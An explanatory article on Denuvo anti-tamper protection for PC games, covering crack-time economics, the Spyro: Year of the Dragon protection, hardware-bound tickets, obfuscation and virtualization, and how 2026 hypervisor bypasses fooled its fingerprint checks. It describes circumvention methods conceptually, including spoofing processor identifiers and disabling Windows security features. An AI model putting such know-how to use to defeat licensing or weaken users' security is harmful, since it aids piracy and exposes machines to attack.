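# Denuvo and protection by delay: crack times, revenue, costs, and the case of released AI models

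## Protecting software that the attacker already has

Denuvo Anti-Tamper is a product that game publishers license to protect their PC games against piracy. Its maker, Denuvo, is based in Salzburg, Austria, and its customers include Electronic Arts, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony. Since the product came out in 2014, pirates have cracked it in many games, sometimes on the day of release and sometimes only after most of a year. Denuvo does not promise its customers that their games will never be cracked. It sells a delay of some weeks or months in which nobody can find a working pirated copy, while the game is new and selling well. Paying for that delay makes sense only under certain conditions, and developers who release AI models for anyone to download now face a similar choice.

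The aim is modest because the buyer of a PC game receives a complete copy that runs on their own machine. An online service, such as a search engine or a bank's website, runs on the operator's computers, and the user sees only the results. The operator can log every request, block suspicious accounts, and fix a weakness for all users at once. The publisher of a game that runs on the buyer's machine can do none of this. The buyer can disconnect the computer from the internet, run the program as often as they like, stop it at any point, inspect its memory, change something and try again. A failed attempt takes them some time, and the publisher never learns of it.

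The Escapist calls protection under these conditions an inherent contradiction, because the user has total control over the machine and a cracker can therefore remove any safeguard the developer adds. A reader explained the technical reason in a comment on Young's column *This Dumb Industry* (2017). The buyer's processor must receive the game's instructions to run them, so a publisher that encrypts the instructions must also deliver the key. Young agrees that unbeatable protection is impossible, but thinks a developer can still make cracking so tedious that it is no longer worth anyone's while.

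Only one skilled person has to do that work, because everybody else can download the result. A pirated game usually appears on private trackers (file-sharing sites with restricted membership) and quickly moves to public ones, where anyone can take it, according to McNally (2026) in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that apparently only two crackers were actively working on Denuvo between 2020 and 2025. In September 2026 the company sued an anonymous person with the username voices38 in a US federal court over 26 games. Earlier that month, that person had published five Denuvo cracks on a single day, as Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. The protection therefore has to hold against the most capable and patient person who takes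 an interest, even though nearly all players are incapable of breaking it.

### Cracks, bypasses and the launch window

Digital rights management (DRM) limits the use of a digital product to licensed buyers. The online store Steam, for instance, has a licence system that ties a game to the account that bought it. US law protects such measures separately from copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Anyone injured by the circumvention may sue, which let Denuvo bring a case over 26 games without owning the copyright in any of them.

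Anti-tamper protection makes a program, including its DRM, hard to analyse or alter. According to The Escapist, a working scheme needs a way to tell whether the user is legitimate and a way to stop the program if they are not, which together make up the DRM. It also needs an anti-tamper layer to prevent a cracker from editing out those two functions. Denuvo told DSOGaming in 2014 that its product was not DRM, because it managed no rights and only protected the licence systems of stores such as Steam and Electronic Arts' Origin. The distinction is sound as a matter of design but matters little to the buyer, because a game with Denuvo requires online activation and limits how many computers can use one licence within a day. Young reviews the competing definitions and treats the product as DRM.

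People defeat these systems with either a crack or a bypass. A crack is a copy of the program with the protection removed or disabled. A bypass leaves the protection in place and uses something outside the game to give its checks the answers they require. Tom's Hardware makes this distinction to explain the bypasses of 2026, which use a hypervisor, software that runs beneath Windows and controls what Windows and the game can see of the hardware. Unlike a crack, a hypervisor bypass requires the pirate to switch off important Windows security features. News reports often call both methods "cracks". The "cracks" circulating in 2016 were bypasses under these definitions. Thomas Goebl, then Denuvo's director of sales and marketing, said in *Game Piracy Isn’t Dead, But It Is On Life Support* (Futter, 2016) that every pirated copy then in circulation worked by imitating the game platform and left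 the game's own program file untouched.

Time-to-crack is the time from a product's release to the first public working crack or bypass, and any figure for it should be labeled as one or the other. It can also be unclear whether a crack counts as working. Futter mentions a pirated version of the game Mad Max that threw players out whenever they opened the map. The launch window is the first weeks after release, when a game earns most of its revenue.

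Sales material tends to blur two aims, preventing copying and delaying it. A product sold to prevent copying has failed as soon as one crack circulates, whereas one sold to delay copying has failed only if the crack comes too early. For a long time vendors claimed to prevent copying. Sony DADC, Sony's disc-manufacturing arm, advertised its SecuROM copy protection in a brochure from around 2006 as the most powerful tool on the market against disc burning, hard-disk recording, internet distribution and professional mass copying. Young recalls that his employer bought an anti-tamper product in about 1998 with the promise of a refund if it was not completely tamper-proof. Hackers broke it in two days, and the employer did not get a refund.

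Well before that, according to The Digital Antiquarian, a history of computer games, some publishers had settled for rudimentary schemes that would deter casual copiers. They reasoned that professionals would crack the game anyway and that the money was better spent on the game itself. Others kept trying to make an uncrackable game, and in the long term they failed every time. Neither group was quite aiming at delay, which means putting real effort into resisting the professionals while expecting to lose to them.

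### Spyro: Year of the Dragon

Insomniac Games did this with Spyro: Year of the Dragon, a PlayStation game released in October 2000. Its programmer Gavin Dodd (2001) described the design and its results in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*, an article for the trade site Gamasutra. The studio's previous game, Spyro 2, had only copy protection, which checked that the console was reading an original disc, and crackers got through it in a little over a week. Dodd and his colleagues assumed that any protection could be cracked, so for the new game they aimed to slow the pirates down "for as long as possible".

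The studio would have liked to repeat the disc check throughout the game, but the check needed the disc drive to itself for about ten seconds, far too long for a player waiting for a level to load, so it ran only at start-up. The studio also added crack protection, code that uses checksums to detect alterations to the game itself. A checksum is a number computed from a block of data, and it will normally change if someone changes the data. Dodd scattered the checksum code throughout the game so that a cracker would have to find and remove every instance. He also ran several overlapping checksums over the same data, which made it almost impossible to alter anything and still match all of them. Different sections of the program checked one another. To slow the cracker's search further, the studio disguised the code on the disc and made the game behave differently when someone ran it under a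 debugger, a tool for halting a program and examining it step by step.

The team gave as much thought to what the game should do once it detected a change. If the game had stopped immediately, the cracker would have known where to look. So the team built four layers of protection, including the disc check, that took effect at different points. With the disc check removed, the game seemed fine at first, but later eggs and gems the player needed to open further levels went missing, the game crashed in odd ways, or (in the European version) the language changed at random. Dodd assumed that crackers mostly do not play the games they crack and would publish as soon as they had removed the protection they knew about. They published several patches that did not work. People on the copying forums wasted discs and blamed the cracking teams, while others who had played only the opening insisted that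 the patch was fine.

A working patch took over two months, and one for the European version took another month. The comparison covers two games from one studio and includes no sales data, and Dodd writes that the effect on piracy is extremely difficult to measure. It is still fairly good evidence that the added layers bought time, because the sequence of failed patches is what one would expect if the crackers were running into those layers one after another. The crack that finally worked also fits this explanation, since the crackers never removed all the checksums. Dodd guesses that they got past the single disc check at start-up and then restored the original data, so that the later checks passed. If so, they broke the protection at the point where loading times had forced a compromise.

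Difficulty attracted crackers as well as deterring them. Dodd noticed that a hard target is more fun to break and brings more prestige the longer it has gone unbroken. Paradox, the group behind the working patch, thanked the "Sony coders" for such interesting protection. But crackers have limited time, and Dodd concluded that every well-protected game delays their work on others, a benefit that a publisher looking only at its own sales would miss.

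### From SecuROM to Denuvo

Denuvo began as DigitalWorks, the part of Sony DADC that developed SecuROM. Its managers bought the unit out and made it a separate company, which Irdeto (2018) dates to 2013. By then SecuROM was unpopular with players, who disliked its activation limits and repeated online checks, and in 2008 it had led to a class action against Electronic Arts over the game Spore. Goebl criticised that older generation of protection, telling Futter that its makers had concentrated on managing licences and less on security. Denuvo would leave licensing to the stores and concentrate on resisting analysis. He compared the result to an onion, in which crackers meet more obstacles as they get deeper. Several of these resemble protections in Spyro, including the measures against debuggers and the checksums that detect later changes.

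Electronic Arts was Denuvo's first customer, and FIFA 15 was the first game to use the software, in September 2014. In January 2018 Irdeto, a Dutch company that specialises in security for digital platforms, bought Denuvo with its 45 employees. Elmar Fischer, Denuvo's sales director, later said that the idea of working with Irdeto had arisen in autumn 2017, when crackers were quickly breaking the protection on some new releases, and that Irdeto's engineers had since helped strengthen the technology. Irdeto now belongs to the French media group Canal+, and changed its chief executive in June 2026, as Roseveare (2026) reported in *Gallant appointed Irdeto CEO*.

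In the interview *Denuvo*, Fischer told GamesIndustry.biz in August 2018 that "there is no uncrackable product" and that Denuvo's goal was to protect initial sales. He said the company would like its games to stay uncracked forever, but that this does not happen in the games industry.

Denuvo had acknowledged the limits of its protection before the run of quick cracks, which suggests that this position was not an excuse for them. In 2014, when by its account no working crack of any of its games existed, it told DSOGaming that no system was infallible, including its own. Goebl named the initial sales window as the goal in January 2016, when a leading Chinese cracking group was close to despair and reporters were asking whether piracy was finished. Later that year he told MCV, for *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy*, that the company managed clients' expectations by always warning them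 that unbreakable protection does not exist. In 2017 Reinhard Blaukovitsch, the managing director, told PCGamesInsider.biz that there had never been an uncrackable offline copy protection and never would be. A smaller aim, he added, was to delay cracks of game updates, so that pirates are left with an old version while buyers get the fixes.

This goal also suits the seller, because the company has not said how long the window lasts. When the publisher Bethesda removed Denuvo from its game Doom, a Denuvo representative said that the protection had "accomplished its purpose" by holding for nearly four months, according to DSOGaming's *Denuvo explains why its anti-tamper tech was removed from DOOM*. Four months is a long time for this kind of protection, but it is not clear whether three weeks would also have counted as success. Fischer and his colleague from Irdeto could not give GamesIndustry.biz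 any figures showing that the protection had raised sales, although Fischer believed that it had a huge impact.

### What decides whether a delay pays

Whether a publisher should buy such a delay depends on how long the protection lasts, how fast the protected value falls, and what the protection costs.

Dodd's figures show roughly how the first two interact. He said that most games make 30 to 50 percent of their total sales in their first two months; Spyro 2 made about half, and Syphon Filter, which came out in the middle of the year, made 30 percent. If, for illustration, one buyer in ten would take a free copy when one was available, two months without a crack would save 5 percent of total sales for a game like Spyro 2 and 3 percent for one like Syphon Filter. If the crack arrives on the first day, the saving is close to zero for both. This is why protection that cannot last even one full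 day will look a lot less valuable to publishers, as Schneier (2017), *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, remarks. Protection that outlasts the sales is also wasteful. heise online's *Games* reports that the economist William Volckmann sees little justification for keeping Denuvo in a game beyond three months.

Insomniac's protection took three to four weeks of one programmer's time, slightly less than 2 percent of the programming budget. It also added about an hour to each disc build and made the game very hard to debug, and testers had to visit every spot where it might mistakenly penalize an honest buyer. A publisher that licenses Denuvo pays a fee, still has to fit the protection into the game, and risks slower performance for paying customers. Some of these burdens last as long as the protection stays in the game. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Denuvo's contracts include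 monthly or per-activation charges, which would give a publisher a reason to remove the protection after the launch window, even if nobody has cracked the game.

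## How Denuvo ties a game to one computer

A game activates when a buyer first starts it, and the publisher may be paying for that activation. The game sends a description of the computer to Denuvo's server, which checks the purchase and returns licence data that work only on that computer. Parts of the game cannot calculate correctly without these data, which is the main reason Denuvo takes longer to remove than an ordinary licence check.

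### From the publisher's build to the player's screen

Irdeto's software adds Denuvo to a finished build, a compiled version of the game that is ready to ship. According to Irdeto's current product page, *Video Game Anti-Piracy*, this is an extra step after compilation, and the developers do not have to change their source code. The software rewrites the program file, replacing selected functions (blocks of code that each do one job, such as working out the damage from a blow) with protected versions. Irdeto and the developers choose these functions together after profiling the game, which means measuring where it spends its time. Protected code runs more slowly, so they want to keep it out of the parts where speed matters.

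The Reloaded project makes software for loading mods, which are changes to a game that players write themselves. According to its documentation, Denuvo obfuscates select functions and leaves the rest of the game largely alone, while SecuROM and its contemporary SafeDisc disrupted the original program throughout. People who write mods for a Denuvo game may wait 30 hours for an analysis program to process the protected file, or find that the one function they need is obfuscated.

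On the first launch, the game collects identifying details about the computer and contacts the server. According to Irdeto, its system confirms with the store that the player owns the game, issues a token bound to the hardware, and allows play only on a matching device. Outside the company, this token is usually called a ticket. Irdeto's product page does not list the details used for matching, but the Russian security site SecurityLab reports in *Why Denuvo Is So Hard to Crack* (2026) that Denuvo requests information about the processor, among other details.

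With a valid ticket on the computer, the game can start offline. Irdeto (2020) said the player later needs to go online after installing an update and after a significant hardware change, when the server issues a new licence to anyone who bought the game. However, Tom's Hardware lists periodic contact with Denuvo's servers among players' complaints, so some games may check more often than Irdeto describes. Reloaded's documentation mentions a separate activation portal for computers that cannot reach the server. Irdeto now counts over 3.4 billion licences issued for more than 450 games, or around 7.5 million per game. Most PC games sell far fewer copies than that, so the total presumably includes many replacement tickets.

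### A damage formula with a missing number

The simplest way to enforce a licence is to write one function that returns yes or no, and to stop the program if it returns no. The *User Manual* for VMProtect, another company's protection software, lists this as a typical mistake. A cracker can change the function to always return yes without understanding how it works. The manual recommends blending the check into the program's real work, so that the program fails if someone skips the check.

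Denuvo applies the same idea to the ticket. According to SecurityLab, a protected function receives the right constants only on the computer the game is tied to. An example with invented numbers shows how this can work.

Suppose a game calculates damage by multiplying a character's strength by 7. Before release, the protection software replaces the 7 with 90, which is 7 plus a secret number, 83, that only the server has. When a buyer starts the game, it computes a fingerprint from the details of the computer, in this case 52, and sends it to the server. The server subtracts 52 from 83 and returns 31 as a ticket. Whenever the game needs the 7, it subtracts the ticket and the fingerprint from the stored 90: 90 − 31 − 52 = 7.

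If the buyer gives the game and the ticket to a friend whose computer has the fingerprint 64, the same calculation comes to −5, and the blow heals the enemy by 50 points. If the friend buys the game, they get a different ticket, and the formula works again.

| | Buyer's computer | Friend's computer, copied ticket | Friend's computer, own ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Ticket | 31 | 31 | 19 |
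| Fingerprint | 52 | 64 | 64 |
| Recovered constant | 7 | −5 | 7 |
| Damage at strength 10 | 70 | −50 | 70 |

The program never tests whether the copy is legitimate, so a cracker has no yes-or-no answer to reverse. It only does a subtraction, which gives a useful result on only one computer. If the cracker deletes the subtraction, the game still lacks the 7 it needs. A new processor may change the fingerprint, and an update may contain new stored values. In either case the old ticket no longer yields the right constants, so the game has to contact the server again.

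The scheme is vulnerable whatever numbers it uses. On a properly licensed computer, the 7 must be in memory at the moment of the multiplication, and it is the same for every player. A cracker who has bought the game can therefore try to find the constant in memory and write it permanently into the program. The altered function then works on any computer without a ticket, so binding the ticket to hardware prevents buyers from sharing their licences but does not stop a finished crack from working on other machines. Denuvo therefore has to use many constants and make them hard to find.

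A real design also needs stronger mathematics than addition, because anyone who adds the buyer's ticket to the buyer's fingerprint gets 83 and can then write tickets for every computer. Cryptography can prevent this if the designers get it right. In 2017, around the release of Assassin's Creed Origins, TechPowerUp described cracking groups that generated their own licence files for Denuvo games within a day and left the protection in place.

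### Hiding the calculation

Obfuscation makes the relevant code hard to recognise. VMProtect's manual lists the usual methods: adding useless instructions and code that never runs, inserting random jumps, and replacing an instruction with others that give the same result. For example, "strength times 7" could become "strength times 8, minus strength", with a few dozen irrelevant operations in between. If strength is 10, the result is still 70. A person reading the code has to work out which operations matter, and SecurityLab reports that the tools that normally turn machine code back into something readable often produce inaccurate results on Denuvo's code.

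Code virtualization is a more thorough form of obfuscation. A PC's processor has a published instruction set, and analysts have good tools for reading it. The obfuscator invents a different instruction set, translates the chosen function into it, and adds an interpreter, a small program that carries out the invented instructions one by one. *VirtSC* (2019), a paper about combining this technique with checksums, describes how the interpreter repeatedly fetches the next instruction, decodes it, and passes control to a handler, the code that carries out that instruction. A counter tracks the interpreter's position in the translated function.

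In the toy game, the damage function might now be the sequence 14, 3, 88, where 14 means "fetch the strength", 3 means "recover the constant" and 88 means "multiply". The game file doesn't list these meanings, so a cracker has to work them out from the handlers. The cracker can run the game one step at a time, but this is tedious because nearly all the steps belong to the interpreter's cycle. To change the function, the cracker must either understand the invented instructions well enough to write in them or rebuild the whole function in ordinary code.

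Virtualization also prevents crackers from copying a program's original instructions from memory, because virtualized code never turns back into ordinary instructions, according to VMProtect's manual. Encrypted code is vulnerable to this kind of copying because it must be decrypted before the processor can run it. Denuvo uses encryption too, according to SecurityLab, but it decrypts a section of code just before it runs and then erases or re-encrypts it, so no single copy of the computer's memory contains the whole program.

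Once a cracker has found the right code and starts to change it, integrity checks detect the alterations, like the checksums in Spyro. The game can use the results of these checks in its calculations. Suppose the function next to the damage formula has a checksum of 12, and the stored value is 102 instead of 90. The game now computes 102 − 12 − 31 − 52, which is again 7. If a cracker edits the neighbouring function and its checksum becomes 15, the result drops to 4 and a blow does 40 points of damage instead of 70. The game keeps running, but the damage is wrong because of an edit to a function that has nothing to do with damage.

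SecurityLab describes longer chains of this kind in Denuvo. One check computes a value, another uses it as a key, a third decrypts code with it and a fourth verifies the result. The checks run in menus, while levels load, during fights and before cutscenes. Removing one may cause a freeze, corrupted data or a quiet exit minutes later in another part of the game. SecurityLab publishes no supporting code or measurements, so its account is better evidence for the general design than for the mix of checks in any particular game.

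It is also hard to reconcile with Irdeto's claim that the protection runs outside the critical parts of play, for example at start-up and during loading. Both could be roughly true, since a few checks during a fight need not take much time. Still, the designers have to trade speed against security. A function that runs only at start-up barely slows the game, but crackers then have a single predictable moment to get past, which seems to be how they broke the protection in Spyro. When protected code runs throughout the game, they have to play and test all of it.

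### Why every game is a new problem

These methods reinforce one another because each blocks an easy way around the others. Without integrity checks, a cracker could alter the code freely and watch what happens. Obfuscation and virtualization keep the cracker from finding and deleting the checks. Even a cracker who has removed every check must still supply the missing constants.

Using more invented instruction sets also makes a game take longer to crack. If learning one set takes 100 hours and each protected function then takes another 2, fifty functions would take 200 hours with one set and 500 with four. VMProtect offers its customers several virtual machines in one program for this reason.

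*Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) notes that popular tools vary the invented instruction set for each program they protect, so that attackers can reuse less of what they have learned. *XuanJia* (2026) explains that obfuscators also typically include few distinct handlers in any one program, so that a single sample does not reveal the complete instruction set. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) describes recent obfuscators that avoid the usual central loop, which would help an analyst locate the interpreter.

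SecurityLab reports the same practice at Denuvo. A new game or build may come with changed virtual instructions, which force the cracker to repeat much of the work, and one update can make months of that work useless. Protection also varies between games because developers choose different functions to protect and license different versions of Denuvo, so a statement that Denuvo lasted ten days or ten months applies to one version in one game.

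Crackers can still reuse some of their work despite this variation. They learn how the seller tends to build its interpreters, and they can write software that does the repetitive part. In the example above, a program that cut the time to learn an instruction set from 100 hours to 5 would reduce the total from 500 hours to 120, and the cracker could use it again on the next game. According to VMProtect's manual, crackers remove many protectors' virtualization automatically or semi-automatically because it is poorly implemented. The delay therefore depends more on whether the seller can keep crackers from automating the work than on how confusing any one function is.

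### Steam, VMProtect and Denuvo Anti-Cheat

News reports and players often confuse Denuvo with other products that a protected game may contain. Steam's own licence system is the most common of these. Valve, which runs Steam, offers developers a "wrapper", a layer around the program that checks ownership and makes sure Steam is running. *Steam DRM*, Valve's documentation for developers, says that the wrapper stops someone from simply copying the game's files to another computer, but that a motivated attacker can easily remove it. Valve recommends combining it with other protection, which Denuvo provides.

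VMProtect is a general-purpose software protection tool, and its relation to Denuvo has been unclear for years. In his 2017 column, Young found contradictions among accounts by people who claimed to have analysed Denuvo. According to one, Denuvo virtualized game functions with a modified version of VMProtect 3 and used a separate library to decrypt the game and resist debuggers. The Chinese cracking group 3DM described an encryption system that needed keys unique to each computer's hardware. These two accounts are compatible if they describe different parts of the product, and SecurityLab's later description includes both virtualized functions and data bound to the computer. TechPowerUp reported that Assassin's Creed Origins used VMProtect as an additional layer alongside Denuvo, and Tom's Hardware dates Denuvo's VMProtect layer to about 2018. These reports are decent evidence that some games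 contained both, but not that the two are the same product.

Denuvo Anti-Cheat is a separate product meant to catch people who cheat in multiplayer games. Irdeto launched it in May 2020 in the multiplayer mode of Doom Eternal (Irdeto, 2020). It installs a kernel-mode driver, which is software that runs with the same high privileges as the core of Windows. The anti-piracy product has no such driver, so complaints about Denuvo running "in the kernel" apply only to Anti-Cheat.

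Irdeto has since made the names more confusing. Its 2022 datasheet, *Anti-Tamper Technology*, used "Anti-Tamper" for the product that delays cracks. Irdeto's current website calls that product Anti-Piracy, and its *Anti-Tamper* page describes part of the anti-cheat range, which is meant to stop cheat makers from analysing and altering a game. The two products probably share technology, since the newer Anti-Tamper also combines encryption, obfuscation, two virtual machines and integrity checks without a driver, but its feature list is not a reliable guide to what protects a game against piracy.

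### Trusting the processor and Windows

This design depends on the computer reporting its real fingerprint. In the toy example, suppose a pirate has the buyer's ticket and a computer whose real fingerprint is 64. If the pirate can make that computer report 52, the calculation is 90 − 31 − 52 and the game works correctly. The pirate does not need to recover the 7 or understand any virtualized code. Denuvo has to assume that the processor and the operating system return accurate information, and the hypervisor bypasses of 2026 worked by making them return false information.

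Denuvo cannot easily detect this. Processors run software at different privilege levels, and software at one level has limited ability to inspect anything more privileged. Games and web browsers run at the least privileged level, called ring 3. The core of Windows has more privileges, and a hypervisor has more still. Tom's Hardware reports that Denuvo runs in ring 3 like any other application and installs no drivers. Its checks therefore reach the hardware only through layers that the computer's owner can replace.

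Irdeto argues in its *Q&A about Denuvo Anti-Cheat and Windows Kernel-Mode Drivers* that an ordinary application can find a cheat hidden in the kernel only if the cheat makes a mistake or the application exploits a flaw in Windows. Irdeto did not want to depend on either, so it gave Anti-Cheat a kernel driver. It added that it understood the limits of ordinary applications well from its experience with Anti-Tamper. The argument is stronger for a hypervisor, which may be able to give false information even to a kernel driver.

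Kirigiri, who has released hypervisor bypasses, probably went too far in concluding that Denuvo will never be able to detect them properly. Imitating a processor perfectly is difficult, and HotHardware says Irdeto could look for unexpected processor identifiers and operations that take the wrong amount of time. But SecurityLab notes that a hypervisor can also correct the timing results, so bypass developers can respond to each new test with a better imitation. Denuvo also can't refuse to run wherever it finds a hypervisor, because many honest buyers have one. Tom's Hardware points out that Microsoft's Hyper-V runs beneath Windows 11 on an ordinary PC. Irdeto has said that it will not respond by moving Denuvo into the kernel or below it.

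The server is the only part of the system outside the pirate's control, but it offers little protection here. It issues a ticket based only on the computer's description of itself. The game can then start offline, which is convenient for the buyer but also means that a computer using someone else's ticket never has to contact the server.

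## How the protection is defeated and what sets the time it takes

The newest way to defeat Denuvo is to feed the game a false fingerprint. Before that, pirates removed or repaired the protected code, misused the activation process, or used an unprotected program file that a publisher had released by mistake. These methods take very different amounts of work, and Denuvo can counter only some of them.

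### Cracks, activation errors and leaked files

A true crack takes the most labour, because the cracker has to get past the obfuscation and integrity checks and permanently insert the missing constants. This could take months for one game, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026). The cracked copy then runs without a ticket, and Denuvo cannot withdraw that copy. voices38 released a full crack of Resident Evil Requiem a little over 40 days after the game came out, and Tom's Hardware noted that it ran much better than the bypassed version already in circulation.

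Pirates can sometimes get past Denuvo's activation step without breaking the protected code. In August 2016 a 19-year-old Bulgarian with the username Voksi found that Denuvo's servers did not distinguish the free demo of Doom from the full game, so an account that held only the demo could activate a pirated copy of the full game. Vice reported that Voksi had spent dozens of hours trying to break Denuvo itself, but took four hours to test, build and release this bypass. He extended it to other protected games, including Just Cause 3 and Total War: Warhammer, and by his own count 650,000 pirated copies ran this way over three days.

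Because the mistake was on the server, Denuvo could fix it for everyone at once, and did so within days. The fix only stopped new activations, and DSOGaming explained that people who had already activated a copy could keep playing offline until the game next needed to activate. Business Insider's *Hackers are playing a cat and mouse game* recounts that hours after the fix, a group called Conspiracy released a true crack of Rise of the Tomb Raider, which had been on sale since January. Another hacker pointed out to Vice that the group had not shown it could crack newer versions of Denuvo quickly.

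A publisher can also undo the protection by accident. Studios add Denuvo to a finished build, so they also have an unprotected one, and someone may upload the wrong file. In the best-known case, press reports in March 2020 described an unprotected program file that came with the Bethesda launcher version of Doom Eternal, alongside the protected one. Pirates needed no skill to use it, however strong the protected file's obfuscation was. Bethesda could remove the file from later downloads but could not recall the copies people already had.

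### The hypervisor bypass

In December 2025, a group called MKDev released a proof of concept for the game Persona 5 Royal, with documentation of how it worked. According to Tom's Hardware, other people then applied the research to Borderlands 4, and later to new games on the day they came out.

Hypervisors ordinarily let several operating systems share one computer, each running as if it had its own hardware. To do this, a hypervisor must be able to respond in place of the hardware. When a program requests the processor's identifying information, the processor can pause the program and hand control to the hypervisor, which supplies a response and lets the program continue. The program has no direct way to check where the response came from. Companies that rent out virtual machines use this mechanism to describe a virtual processor, and the bypass uses it to give Denuvo the responses it would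 receive on a properly licensed computer.

Denuvo's own tests also run above the hypervisor, which can falsify their results, so Denuvo can only look for flaws in the imitation. Stronger protection may still delay a bypass. TechSpot reported that the bypass for the Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection took a few days, while others had taken hours, apparently because its protection was a bit harder to get past.

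Pirates had to weaken their own computers to use the method. Daniel Butschek, Irdeto's head of communications, told TorrentFreak that users must disable several Windows protections, and named three:

- Virtualization-based security, which uses Microsoft's own hypervisor to keep sensitive parts of Windows in an isolated area of memory.
- Hypervisor-enforced code integrity, which uses that isolation to check code before it may run in the Windows kernel.
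- Driver signature enforcement, which refuses to load drivers that lack a recognized signature.

Microsoft's hypervisor already occupies the level that the bypass needs, and the pirates' hypervisor is signed only by its own makers. The first version also required users to turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer, but the developers later removed that requirement.

A hypervisor that can deceive Denuvo can deceive antivirus software in the same way. An administrator of the forum where most of the bypasses appear warned that, even if the driver's authors were honest, a serious flaw in it could give an attacker complete and undetectable access. Users can turn the Windows protections back on after playing, though Tom's Hardware expects few to bother. As of late March 2026, TorrentFreak knew of no major incident linked to the bypasses, but it described significant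 performance and stability problems on Intel processors.

Some pirates treat the bypass as a stopgap for these reasons. FitGirl, who distributes compressed copies of pirated games, at first refused to carry any bypass that required users to turn off security features. Once users no longer had to disable Secure Boot, FitGirl began publishing bypasses, labeling them visibly and promising to replace each one with a true crack if one appeared. If a game is bypassed on its first day and cracked on its fortieth, its protection has therefore failed twice, and the crack reaches people who would not have risked using the bypass.

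The bypass mainly reduced the work needed for each additional game. After the method appeared, TechSpot reported tens of new bypass releases a day.

### A simple model of the delay

A short formula captures most of what sets the time needed to crack or bypass a game:

$$T = \frac{R + G}{N \times S}$$

Here $R$ is the research still needed on that version of the protection, $G$ is the work specific to the game, $N$ is the number of skilled people working on it and $S$ is their speed.

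Suppose a new version of Denuvo takes 600 hours to understand, and each game that uses it then takes another 120 hours to crack by hand. A single cracker working 30 hours a week needs 24 weeks for the first game. The second game with the same version needs only the 120 hours, or 4 weeks. If the cracker then automates most of the repetitive work, leaving 30 hours per game, each later game with that version takes a week.

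| Game | Research left (hours) | Game-specific work (hours) | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First with a new version | 600 | 120 | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Second, by hand | 0 | 120 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Later games, with the software | 0 | 30 | 1 week | Half a week |
| First with the next version, if half the research carries over | 300 | 30 | 11 weeks | 5.5 weeks |

Writing the software also takes time. If it takes 180 hours and saves 90 hours per game, a cracker recovers that time after two games, so writing it makes sense for someone who expects many games with the same version but not for someone who cares about only one.

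The same formula applies to a bypass. Suppose one takes 400 hours to develop and 3 hours to adapt to each game. The first game would take over 13 weeks, and the next would take an afternoon. Ten games would take 430 hours, compared with 1,800 for cracking all ten by hand. A bypass that seems unimportant when it first works on one game can therefore defeat the protection on most others a few months later.

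The seller can raise $R$ by changing the version often and raise $G$ by protecting different functions in each game. An updated version does not affect copies already in circulation, since pirates can keep the old build.

$N$ is probably the least predictable of the four because it is so small. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) credits Voksi with much if not most of the work on Denuvo up to that point, which he openly described as a personal grudge against the technology. When two people do nearly all the cracking and one loses interest, the expected time doubles even if the product hasn't improved. The expected time can fall just as abruptly. In early September 2026, when pirates had been relying almost entirely on voices38, a cracker called 0xZeOn returned with a crack of Far Cry 5, and Notebookcheck remarked that several committed people could defeat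 new games even faster.

The model leaves out time when nobody is working on a game. Far Cry 5 was one of six games whose cracks appeared over two days. None of the six games was released in 2026, and some had been on sale for years, perhaps with nobody working on them for much of that time. A long time-to-crack may mean that a game was hard to crack or that it was a low priority, and the date of the crack alone doesn't show which. The model also assumes that two people can split the research evenly, which is optimistic for work that may depend on having one good idea.

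### Measuring an attacker's effort

Researchers have tried since the 1990s to measure the quantities in the numerator. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed judging obfuscation by three properties. Potency is how much harder the code becomes for a person to understand. Resilience is how well the code withstands an automatic deobfuscator, a program that tries to undo the obfuscation. Cost is the extra time and memory the protected program uses.

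They defined potency with a formula. If $E(P)$ is a complexity score for the original program and $E(P')$ the score after obfuscation, the potency is

$$\frac{E(P')}{E(P)} - 1$$

so a transformation that raises the score from 40 to 100 has a potency of 1.5. The score might count operators, branches or the depth of nested conditions. The trouble is that these are easy to inflate. Inserting tests like "if 5 equals 2" adds branches and raises the score, but a simple tool can delete every one of them.

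Resilience covers this weakness. It has two parts: the time a programmer needs to build an effective deobfuscator, which belongs to $R$, and the time and memory the deobfuscator needs to run, which belong to $G$. Obfuscation that is slow to read by hand but easy to undo automatically would therefore delay the first crack of a version but few of the later ones. The paper rated code virtualization, which it called table interpretation, among the most effective transformations and among those with the most overhead. Each layer of interpretation usually made code about ten times slower, so the paper recommended virtualization only for code that accounts for little of the running time or needs very strong protection.

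A complexity score does not measure how many hours it takes to defeat the protection. Collberg and colleagues conceded that any such measure must be rather vague because it depends partly on human cognitive abilities. Later researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) finds problems in several definitions of potency and resilience and proposes new ones.

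*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 571 papers. Of the 248 that implemented obfuscation for legitimate software, 79 percent measured its overhead, 39 percent its potency and 16 percent its resilience. Over a third did not measure its strength at all. De Sutter and colleagues suspect that researchers find strength too complex or time-consuming to measure, partly because there is often no agreed method. Slowdown is easier to measure.

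Experiments with people would come closest to measuring $R$ and $G$ directly, but only 20 of the 571 papers presented any. Many used students and small programs, and only five papers had experiments lasting a full working day or more. The experiments by Ceccato and colleagues, published in 2017 and 2019, are much closer to Denuvo's situation. As De Sutter and colleagues describe them, professional security experts had 30 days to attack real mobile software in which seven to nine protections worked together. Only two other papers combined more than two protections. But the experiments by Ceccato and colleagues involved only a handful of people and a few programs, too few to estimate how many weeks an extra layer adds.

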